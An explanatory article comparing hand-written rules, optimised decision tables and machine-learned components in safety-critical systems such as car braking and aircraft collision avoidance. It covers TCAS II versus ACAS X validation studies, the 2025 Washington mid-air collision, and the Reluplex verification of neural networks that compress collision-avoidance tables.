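# Whether machine learning makes safety-critical systems safer than hand-written rules

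## What is compared and how safety is measured

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a hospital ventilator. Computers have made decisions in such systems for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote explicit rules for them to follow. Engineers can now also have a computer work out the best action in advance from a mathematical model of the situation, or use machine learning to fit a component to recorded data. Researchers have compared these approaches, with varying care, in aircraft collision avoidance, automatic braking, self-driving cars, hospital alarms and the reading of electrocardiograms.

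*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk, so judging whether one design is safer than another means comparing their rates of harm.

### Four ways to build a brake

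Consider a device in a car that must decide, many times a second, whether to brake.

In a rule-based design, decisions follow conditions and thresholds that people wrote. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact controller of this kind. For every object in the car's path, the controller computes the deceleration needed to stop short of that object, and it acts on the largest value. The car keeps its speed if that value is below 1.0 m/s², slows from 1.0, and brakes hard from 3.5. For a stationary object at distance d, a car travelling at speed v needs a deceleration of v²/(2d), so anyone can check the controller's decision by hand. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), an object 40 metres ahead requires 2.8 m/s² and the car slows, while an object 30 metres ahead requires 3.75 m/s² and the car brakes hard.

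With optimised logic, a computer calculates the thresholds. Engineers supply a model of how the situation may develop and how noisy the sensors are, and assign a penalty to each outcome. The computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an episode of hard braking has a penalty of 1. If braking now would certainly prevent the collision, braking is the better choice once the chance that waiting ends in a crash exceeds one in a thousand. Each choice also changes the later options, so the computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision, filling in the best action for each combination of distance and speed. This procedure is called dynamic programming. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a table for aircraft that an ordinary desktop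 computer produced with this method in about ten minutes. People may estimate the model from data, but the procedure does not use examples of good decisions.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training. For the brake, engineers might collect thousands of recordings, label the moments when the car should have braked, and adjust a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. As the National Academies committee points out, the training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete.

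A hybrid design divides the work between learned components and hand-written rules. In the full system of Pham Cong and colleagues, a neural network finds vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image, and the fixed thresholds determine the response. In self-driving terms, the network handles perception, which turns sensor data into objects and positions, and the controller is a simple planner, the part that chooses path and speed. In another kind of hybrid, a learned component makes the decision, and a guard, which is a fixed check, can block or replace its output. Because so many real systems are hybrids, which job the learned part does usually matters more than whether there is one.

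### A better part in a system that is no safer

A more accurate detector can make a car more dangerous. For example, a car is more dangerous with a detector that finds 98 of 100 objects but misses two pedestrians in the lane than with one that finds 95 and misses five parked cars well away from the road ahead. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore distinguishes safe from unsafe mis-detections, and warns that the usual accuracy metrics often lump them together.

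Pham Cong and colleagues found something similar in real images. They ran one detector and one braking controller at several image resolutions on three driving datasets. They scored the whole system by braking episodes, stretches in which the car either needed to brake or did brake. With images 640 pixels wide, the system caught 67.5 percent of the episodes that required braking, and 56.6 percent of its braking was warranted. At the camera's full resolution, with nearly eight times as many pixels, the figures were 67.4 and 57.4 percent. Higher resolution helps a detector find small and distant objects, but apparently few of the additional objects it found mattered for braking.

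Using high resolution selectively helped more. The team calculated where an unseen object would change the controller's decision, then used high resolution only in those places and on the objects already causing the car to brake. The share of braking that was warranted rose to 64.0 percent with about 7 percent of the camera's pixels, although the system caught slightly fewer of the required braking episodes (64.8 percent).

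Accidents can also happen when every part of a system meets its requirements but the parts interact in an unsafe way. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call these system failures and distinguish them from component failures. They classify many of the worst recent disasters, including the Boeing 737 crashes that involved the MCAS flight-control software, as at least partly system failures.

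### Safer than what

Researchers can compare a new design with a rule-based system, a human, or no system, and the result of one comparison does not carry over to the others. In an invented example, drivers without a braking device have ten rear-end crashes per ten million kilometres, drivers with a rule-based device have six, and drivers with a learned device have eight. The learned device is safer than no device but less safe than the rule-based one. Neither comparison shows how the learned device would perform in a car without a driver, because a human did most of the braking in both.

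The human baseline is also less demanding than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles, or roughly three per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, which is some 300 times lower. A self-driving car could therefore be much safer than human drivers and still fall far short of aviation's standard. The public might not accept such a car. Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, thought even a tenfold improvement on human drivers "nowhere near good enough".

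### Hits, false alarms and rankings

The two main measures for any device that raises alarms are sensitivity, the share of real events that it flags, and positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are followed by a real event.

Suppose the braking device must decide whether to brake 10,000 times, and braking is needed in 200 of those cases (2 percent). The table compares two versions of the device that differ only in specificity, the share of harmless cases in which the device does not brake.

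| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 99% | 96% |
| Real events flagged | 198 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| False alarms | 98 | 392 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 34% |

Three points of specificity look trivial, yet they halve the value of each alarm. The reason is that harmless moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones, as the formula makes plain:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

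In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015), Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues calculated the rates for hospital wards, where about 2 percent of patients deteriorate on a given day.

Many papers report a third number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a score ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two moments that need braking score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the device orders three of the four possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. Researchers can compute the AUROC without choosing an alarm threshold, but a working device needs one, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better performance at that threshold. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up hospital scores. The one with the higher AUROC (0.93) catches 85 percent of cases at a positive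 predictive value of about 11 percent, so staff examine about nine patients for each case they find. The other (0.88) catches 70 percent at a value of 30 percent, so staff examine only about three patients per case, and a busy ward might well prefer it.

### Replaying a recording, or driving the car

An open-loop test gives the device a recording of a human driving and scores its outputs against what the driver did. The outputs don't affect the recording, so if the device brakes half a second late, it loses a few marks and the next frame still shows the car in the good position the driver had reached. In a closed-loop test, the device's actions change what happens next. Late braking shrinks the gap, which makes the next decision harder, and small errors can compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise manoeuvres that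 differ from the recorded one but are equally valid, and that the other road users in a recording cannot react to the device.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results for driving software tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths predicted the closed-loop driving score poorly. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and with so few systems that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The system whose planned paths were closest to the recordings had the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score based on collisions, leaving the road and progress predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

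Some rankings still reversed between the two tests. SafeDrive, which had the best collision scores, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test, apparently because the simulator penalises slow driving. Closed-loop scores should therefore be read with care too, since a driving score combines safety with arriving on time, and a lower score does not necessarily mean more crashes.

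### How much each kind of evidence can carry

Retrospective data are the weakest evidence on whether a system reduces harm, because they show what a device would have flagged in old records but not how a nurse or driver would have responded. Simulation can show the effects of actions, but only with modelled people and sensors. Field records count real injuries, but the groups are rarely directly comparable, because the vehicles or patients with the new system tend to differ from those without it. Controlled trials provide the strongest evidence because the device is assigned at random, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is due to the device.

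None of this works for very rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours of testing without a failure, the odds of another n hours without one are only about even. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would need to test for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Simulations have the same difficulty even with much more common failures. In a closed-loop test of 465 simulated drives by Pham Cong and colleagues, preventable collisions occurred in about eight drives with the detector at 512 pixels and about five at 960, too few to show that the higher resolution was safer.

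Aviation engineers examine a system's design so that they need fewer hours of failure-free operation as evidence of safety. If their analysis makes them 95 percent confident that the system contains no faults, then n hours without failure make it likely that the system will run for about 10n more without failure. This method works only for designs that people can understand well enough to be that confident.

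### The general arguments

The best argument for rules is probably that people can inspect them, check them against a specification, and predict how they will behave in situations that no training set covered. For example, it is easy to prove that the controller above brakes hard whenever avoiding an object requires a deceleration of 3.5 m/s². Nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car, so verification of a vision network has to rely on testing. The formula v²/2d holds for a fallen tree as well as for a truck, provided the perception system detects the tree. There is no such assurance that a learned component will work in unfamiliar situations. The National Academies committee cites a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, then lost easily to human pilots after a small change to the track.

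Hand-written rules can lose these advantages, and even a predictable rule can be wrong. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes the hand-crafted logic on today's airliners as containing rules "whose justification has been lost". Bloomfield and Rushby recall the expert systems of the 1980s, in which individually sensible rules could contradict each other or leave gaps.

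The case for learning also starts from people's inability to specify a car in pixels, which means they have to teach the concept by example. This approach cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26 percent with older methods to under 3 percent. If this argument is right, learned components should do better than hand-written rules at recognition, but help much less where the inputs are already a few clean numbers, such as altitude and closing speed.

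Two further arguments concern uncertainty and false alarms. A system that tracks probabilities can weigh the chance that a threat is real against the drawbacks of reacting. If it detects an unidentified object 100 metres ahead, for example, it can slow down and look again. It should also raise fewer needless alarms at the same sensitivity, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report fewer unnecessary alerts for their aircraft table. But that table was computed by optimisation, not learned from examples, so any advantage it has over the rules comes from the probabilistic model and the stated penalties.

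### The reliability gap

The best image classifier cited in the National Academies report, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the report's committee, calling it "a critical gap". Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, attributed part of the gap to machine-learning researchers' habit of focusing on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers focus on the worst case.

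The two figures are hard to compare because one is a share of photographs and the other, at least in aviation, is a rate per hour of operation. A car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and one wrong label doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The direction of the finding still seems right, and regulators are similarly cautious in their approval standards.

The finding also does not extend to machine learning in general, because the numbers cover only image recognition, a perception task, and describe a component on its own. The committee recommends designing the system to tolerate the component's errors, with additional sensors such as radar and lidar, fault detection, and components that report when their output is uncertain. It does not propose returning to hand-written rules for recognising pedestrians, where such rules are least useful.

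## Fixed rules against computed tables in aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance allows an unusually direct comparison between hand-written rules and optimised logic. TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows hand-written rules. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed as its successor, looks up its decisions in a computed table. Other aircraft report their altitude by radio and the reply time gives their distance, so neither system has to recognise anything in an image. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction as TCAS II. Researchers can therefore run both systems through identical simulated encounters and count the near collisions.

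*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as the final layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. They matter most in the last minute before two aircraft would meet. A traffic advisory warns the pilots that another aircraft is close and helps them spot it. A resolution advisory gives them an instruction, such as to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, that takes priority over a controller's instructions.

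Real collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Earlier modelling cited by Katz and colleagues gives TCAS II a risk ratio of about 1/8 if only one aircraft carries it and about 1/62 if both carry it and both crews respond. ACAS X therefore has to improve on rules that are already very effective.

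### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, altitude and approximate bearing. It treats each aircraft as flying straight at constant speed, and divides distance by closing speed to get a rough time to the closest point of approach. For two jets five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that time is 20 seconds.

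TCAS II compares this time and the predicted miss distance with fixed thresholds, and issues an advisory if both are below their thresholds. The time threshold ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR).

To issue a resolution advisory, TCAS first chooses between up and down. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second allowance for the pilot's reaction, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then projects several instructions in that direction and selects the weakest one that provides the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the better direction is down. The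 options are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. The pilots are told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute because that is the weakest option that achieves 400 feet.

The full logic needs many more rules. Some determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction, and another withholds resolution advisories when the other aircraft's track is too uncertain.

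### Why the rules became hard to change

Straight-line projection works badly when an aircraft is about to change its path. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and its pilots plan to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it still has 500 feet to climb, it is 1,500 feet below the other aircraft, and a straight-line projection puts both at the same altitude in 30 seconds. At high altitude this is inside the time threshold, so TCAS II may order an unnecessary manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) treats levelling off in this way as the main cause of unwanted resolution advisories in Europe.

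A shorter threshold would remove some of these alerts, but it would also leave pilots less time in a real emergency. An exception for aircraft expected to level off would need its own exception for those that don't. Katz and colleagues explain that any change to the rules or their parameters can have far-reaching, hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and alert rates. Even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. The rules still reflect the aircraft and traffic of the 1990s, and nuisance alerts have increased as traffic has grown, especially around busy airports.

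The projections also assume that pilots will behave as expected. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues regard the fixed assumptions in the logic as one factor in that accident.

### How a computer fills in the ACAS X table

The ACAS X table lists an expected cost for every available instruction in every situation, and the system selects the instruction with the lowest cost. For vertical manoeuvres, five variables describe the situation:

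- the altitude difference between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of the system's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the instruction already in force, if any
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The last variable represents the whole horizontal geometry, which keeps the table manageable. If each variable could take 20 values, five variables would give 3.2 million combinations and seven would give 1.28 billion.

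A probabilistic model describes how each situation may develop. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The pilot's reaction time is also random, whereas TCAS II always allows five seconds. Engineers then assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

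As with the brake, dynamic programming works backwards from the possible collision, using the same formula at each step:

cost of an action now = its immediate cost + the average, over the possible next situations, of the lowest cost available in each

In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. In a dangerous situation, the collision risk is 0.20 without a climb and 0.05 with one. The expected penalty is 0.20 for staying silent and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 for ordering a climb, so the system alerts. In a mild situation, the risks are 0.004 and 0.001. The expected penalty is 0.004 for staying silent and 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 for ordering a climb, so the system stays silent, even though a climb would remove three quarters of the risk.

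One second earlier, the aircraft might be in a situation that is equally likely to lead to the dangerous situation or the mild one. The expected penalty for waiting is the average of the penalties for the best option in each, (0.06 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.032. If an immediate climb would leave a collision risk of 0.025, its penalty would be 0.035. Waiting is slightly better because half the time no alert will be necessary. The computer repeats this calculation for every situation to fill the table.

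Katz and colleagues show the same behaviour in a simplified table. When both aircraft are in level flight at almost the same altitude and still have time, the best action is to wait until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The table also recommends nothing just before an unavoidable collision, when neither a climb nor a descent would help, and nobody wrote a rule for either case.

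### How the system allows for imperfect sensors

TCAS II bases its decisions on a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed. ACAS X keeps a set of possible situations, each with a probability, and averages the table's values for them, weighted by probability.

Suppose the sensors indicate a 90 percent chance of the mild situation above and a 10 percent chance of the dangerous one. The expected penalty for staying silent is 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0236. The expected penalty for ordering a climb is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0159, so the system orders a climb. A system that considered only the more likely situation would stay silent.

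The same method can produce tables for other aircraft. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and other rotorcraft. These versions can also order turns, using tables with horizontal variables such as bearing and relative heading. ACAS Xo adds modes to ACAS Xa to prevent unwanted alerts in special operations, such as approaches to parallel runways.

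### What came from data and what people decided

The ACAS X table is optimised logic, not a trained neural network. The NLR study does point out a family resemblance to machine learning. Reinforcement learning finds actions that maximise a reward in a system that is usually not fully known, and dynamic programming does the same for a system whose workings are known. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to compress the tables, but that is a different design.)

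Engineers used radar data mainly in the simulations that tested the table. To generate realistic encounters, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted statistical models to months of American radar recordings. One of these models drew on 5.8 million encounters from 180 radars. The models capture how the features of an encounter depend on each other, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. Part of ACAS X was therefore fitted to data, but that part is used only on the ground, to generate test cases.

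Engineers used the simulations to refine the table. For 15 months they alternated between measuring its performance and adjusting the logic, partly by hand and partly with automated optimisation. Early versions had penalties only for near collisions and for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. According to the NLR study, the developers later needed considerably more penalties to get acceptable behaviour, including some that depended on vertical separation and closing speed. FAA officials, European air traffic researchers, manufacturers and pilots' associations had an interest in how the penalties balanced safety against unnecessary alerts.

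One of the main arguments for optimised logic is that it is easier to update, but this applies mostly to installation. Manufacturers only have to load a new table, which is easier than installing a new set of rules. Designers still have to make many judgements about which alerts are unwelcome, expressed as costs instead of thresholds, and rerun the simulations to see the effect of changing a cost.

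ACAS X also keeps some fixed rules. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and tells the other not to climb or not to descend. ACAS X enforces this by adding a very large penalty to the forbidden instructions when it reads the table. It discourages descents near the ground in a similar way, and below certain altitudes it issues no resolution advisories.

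### The European validation

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in simulation. Its analysts built a model of close encounters from over 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Where TCAS had issued a resolution advisory, they removed the advisory's effect from the flight paths. They then generated as many encounters as would be expected in about 30 billion flight hours and simulated them with each system. The simulated pilots either responded in the standard way, with a five-second delay, or did not respond.

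When both crews followed their advisories, ACAS Xa gave a safety benefit of 16 to 24 percent over TCAS II, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite-derived position. The benefit was about 47 percent when one crew did not follow its advisories.

These percentages most likely refer to the risk that remains with a system on board. If TCAS II on both aircraft leaves roughly 1.6 percent of the original risk (1/62), cutting that by a fifth would leave about 1.3 percent, which is a real improvement but a small one compared with the risk TCAS II had already removed.

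The difference in alerts was larger, with ACAS Xa issuing about 60 percent fewer resolution advisories. The NLR study cites an estimate of one advisory every 7,259 flight hours in core European airspace, which a reduction of this size would change to one every 18,000 hours or so. Fewer needless instructions might also make pilots more willing to obey the rest, although EUROCONTROL's simulations could not test this.

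TCAS II did better than ACAS Xa in several respects. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it was more effective when both aircraft had a system and both crews obeyed. EUROCONTROL says this difference is a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall benefit, and that ACAS Xa's advantage when one crew disobeys more than offsets it. ACAS Xa also caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet, which could occasionally bring an aircraft close to a third one.

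In recorded encounters in which the aircraft came very close, TCAS II issued a resolution advisory 97 percent of the time and ACAS Xa 85 percent. In every encounter without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no resulting harm. EUROCONTROL treats these omissions as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts and recommends that pilots learn about them in training. When the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa also failed more often than TCAS II to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before a resolution advisory (104 encounters against 71).

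Overall, EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations. The study is strong evidence about the logic because both systems faced the same traffic. It is weaker evidence about future accidents because the analysts did not explicitly model future traffic, and every result depends on how accurately the simulation represents pilots and instruments.

### Altimeter errors

The NLR study examined those two assumptions. Validation studies, including EUROCONTROL's, usually simulate an encounter without altimeter errors, record the vertical miss distance, and then calculate the probability that an altimeter error would have turned the miss into a near collision. This saves computing time, but it assumes that the error would not have changed the instructions.

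The NLR researchers fed the errors into the systems during the simulation instead. They ran each set of 50,000 artificial encounters 20 times, with different random errors each time. Small errors sometimes had large effects. In one encounter where only one crew responded, TCAS II told that crew to level off and climb, and the aircraft missed each other by 1,380 feet. With slightly different errors, it told the same crew to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed within 53 feet vertically.

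The usual shortcut often made both systems look safer than they were, and the bias was consistently larger for ACAS Xa. For encounters with turns but no changes in vertical speed, it underestimated the probability of a near collision by 5.3 percent for TCAS II and 38.8 percent for ACAS Xa. One possible explanation in the study is that the developers tuned the costs using estimates that relied on the same shortcut. The table would then have been fitted slightly too closely to the test, a familiar problem in machine learning that can evidently affect optimised logic too.

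The correction does not reverse the overall comparison when pilots respond in the standard way. The table below shows how many more or fewer near collisions remained with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, with sensor errors included. The figures for turns with both crews responding, and most of those in the last column, are calculated from the study's rates and ratios.

| What the aircraft do | Both crews respond | One crew does not respond |
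|---|---|---|
| Fly straight | Almost none with either system | About 53% fewer |
| Turn | About 97% fewer | About the same |
| Change vertical speed | 11% fewer | About 28% fewer |
| Turn and change vertical speed | 13% fewer | About 19% more |

ACAS Xa's large advantage when aircraft are turning shows the weakness of straight-line projection. In one example, TCAS II gave its first instructions only about five seconds before the aircraft met, which is no longer than the standard reaction time. ACAS Xa gave 27 seconds' warning, telling the climbing aircraft to level off, and the two aircraft missed each other by 456 feet.

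ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS II shrank when the researchers varied the pilots' timing, and disappeared in the most complicated encounters. In encounters with changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa also caused more near collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The study suggests that the more general rules in TCAS II may cope better with sensor errors because they were not optimised in such detail.

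The table is not a forecast for real traffic. All the encounters took place at about 12,000 feet, within the altitude band where EUROCONTROL also found TCAS II slightly better when crews obeyed instructions. The researchers chose the mix of manoeuvres, used a development version of ACAS Xa, and did not let it use satellite-based position reports. Straight flight is far more common than the combination of turning and levelling off, which may be why the 53 percent in the first row is close to EUROCONTROL's overall figure of 47 percent for a crew that does not respond.

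### Pilots who do not respond

Whether pilots respond matters far more than which system they have. In the NLR simulations, when pilots responded in the standard way, at most about 4 in 1,000 encounters that were heading for a near collision still ended in one. When each crew instead had a 10 percent chance of ignoring every instruction, the rate rose to between 10 and 21 in 1,000, depending on the system and the type of encounter. Both crews ignored their instructions in about 10 in 1,000 encounters, and no collision avoidance logic can help when that happens.

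If pilots who had ignored the first instruction usually followed later ones, between 1 and 9 encounters in 1,000 ended in a near collision. Under this assumption, TCAS II and ACAS Xa each did better in two of the four types of encounter.

A survey of 3,800 pilots cited in the study implies that crews do not follow about 11 percent of resolution advisories, close to the assumed 10 percent. Radar data from the areas around 20 large US airports suggest a much higher figure, with crews not responding to 38 percent of instructions to climb or descend, even when approaches to parallel runways are excluded. Training is the traditional remedy, but some Airbus aircraft can also follow the instructions automatically. If this prevents most non-responses, it probably improves safety more than a better table would.

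### How regulators accepted the table

New collision avoidance systems go through standards committees before regulators approve equipment. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe bring together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The designers of ACAS X reported its performance to these committees, and other organisations evaluated it independently. RTCA's *SC147 WG75 2022 11 15 Minutes* (2023) record that members considered analyses from EUROCONTROL and the FAA before settling the scope of the revised standard.

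The standard includes the decision logic, as computer code for ACAS X and as pseudocode for TCAS II. Every manufacturer therefore implements the same logic, and the committees can examine it once for all of them. The table also stays fixed in flight rather than learning from experience, so the simulations are relevant to the product airlines would install.

The developers supplemented the simulations with flight tests. They flew 279 scripted encounters, which they used to check the simulation tools and find performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither test was large enough to measure collision risk, but both could reveal practical problems that the simulations had missed.

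The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, then added the system to its standards as an additional option in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*. Europe took longer to allow ACAS Xa. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the rule change in *NPA 2023-04* (2023), and a European Union (2025) regulation now accepts either system on larger aircraft. The regulation came into force on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

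### Whether airliners already use it

Airlines may not have installed ACAS Xa even though its use is permitted. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation from September 2023 (Maggard, 2023), reported that the FAA had neither received nor granted any applications for certification under its ACAS Xa standard. The standard had taken effect three and a half years earlier, and the FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment 18 months earlier.

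The International Federation of Airworthiness has since stated that ACAS Xa is "in the field today" and is replacing TCAS II as airlines update their avionics. Public FAA and EASA documents do not appear to confirm this. The European ATM Master Plan gives planning dates of the end of 2025 for initial operation and the end of 2035 for full operation. Airlines in the United States and Europe appear to be allowed to use ACAS Xa, but its actual use on airliners remains unconfirmed. The case that it is safer than TCAS II therefore rests on simulations and test flights, not on accident records.

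### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributed the accident to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The jet carried TCAS II, which worked as designed.

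Wagner (2026) presented the investigators' simulations of the collision avoidance systems in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because the jet was already too low. TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories to descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground or to climbing aircraft below 1,100 feet. Its designers chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts.

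In a simulation of the same circumstances, ACAS Xa issued the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. The crew would have had more time to look for the helicopter, but pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS II, so its table could not have produced an instruction to climb or descend. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent.

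A hand-written limit thus mattered more in this accident than the choice between rules and a table. A 300-foot limit may not be better everywhere, because lower limits could bring back nuisance alerts at airports, where pilots are busy and close to the ground. ACAS Xa alerts less often, which may make a lower limit more practical, but the investigators simulated only one accident, which is too little evidence to tell.

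With a development version of ACAS Xr on board the helicopter, the simulated risk fell by more than 50 percent, even with the jet's TCAS II and its altitude limits unchanged. In a separate simulation, the investigators gave the jet a system that receives the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft. Its crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The earlier alert came largely from better information about the helicopter's position.

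The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also wants the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely use lower altitude limits and, if so, to require them.

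## Learned components with a fixed check around them

Computed tables can be too large for aircraft computers. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the table for turns took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still needed over 2 gigabytes, and older aircraft computers need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes. Newer computers could hold it, but certifying them for aircraft is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table, which replaced optimised logic with a learned component that sometimes gives the wrong instruction.

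Engineers can put a guard around a learned component. How much safety the guard adds depends on how much information it has about the correct output. If the component was trained to copy a table, the guard can store the correct output for every input in the table, whereas a guard on a controller that steers by camera can only check for signs of trouble.

### Copying a table into a network

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table of scores for five instructions (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) in each of 120 million situations. They trained a network to output the five scores from the seven numbers that describe a situation. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

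An error in a score matters most when it changes which instruction scores best. The best two scores are often nearly equal, so a small error can change the choice. A network trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, reproduced the table's turn instructions in only 72 to 74 percent of cases. Adding a larger penalty for errors that lowered the best instruction's score or raised another's increased this to between 90 and 94 percent. Over the whole table, the network chose a different instruction in about 2 percent of situations.

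In 1.5 million simulated encounters, there were 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters with the network and 1.55 with the table. The network probably did better because its output changes smoothly between the points in the table, whereas the table-based system used the entry for the nearest point.

However, the network took 50 times as long to compute an answer. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These were as fast as the table, but the first set had 25 percent more near collisions. After two changes to the training, the rate was nearly the same as the table's (1.45 against 1.47 per 10,000), but the networks reversed their instructions slightly more often.

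### What Reluplex proved

A network that avoids collisions well on average can still order a turn towards the other aircraft in a small group of situations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method of the same name for proving that a network never gives a particular output within a chosen range of inputs.

The method works on networks made of ReLU nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If engineers knew which nodes were at zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard software could check whether any input leads to the forbidden output. But each of the 45 small networks has 300 nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of zero and positive nodes.

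Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive nodes. It starts with values that satisfy the linear equations but may break the activation rule for some nodes, and repairs those nodes one at a time. If the same node keeps breaking the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the node at zero and one with it active. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input can produce the forbidden output. If the repairs succeed, they yield an input that does.

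The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the table, which confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulations. They planned to retrain that network.

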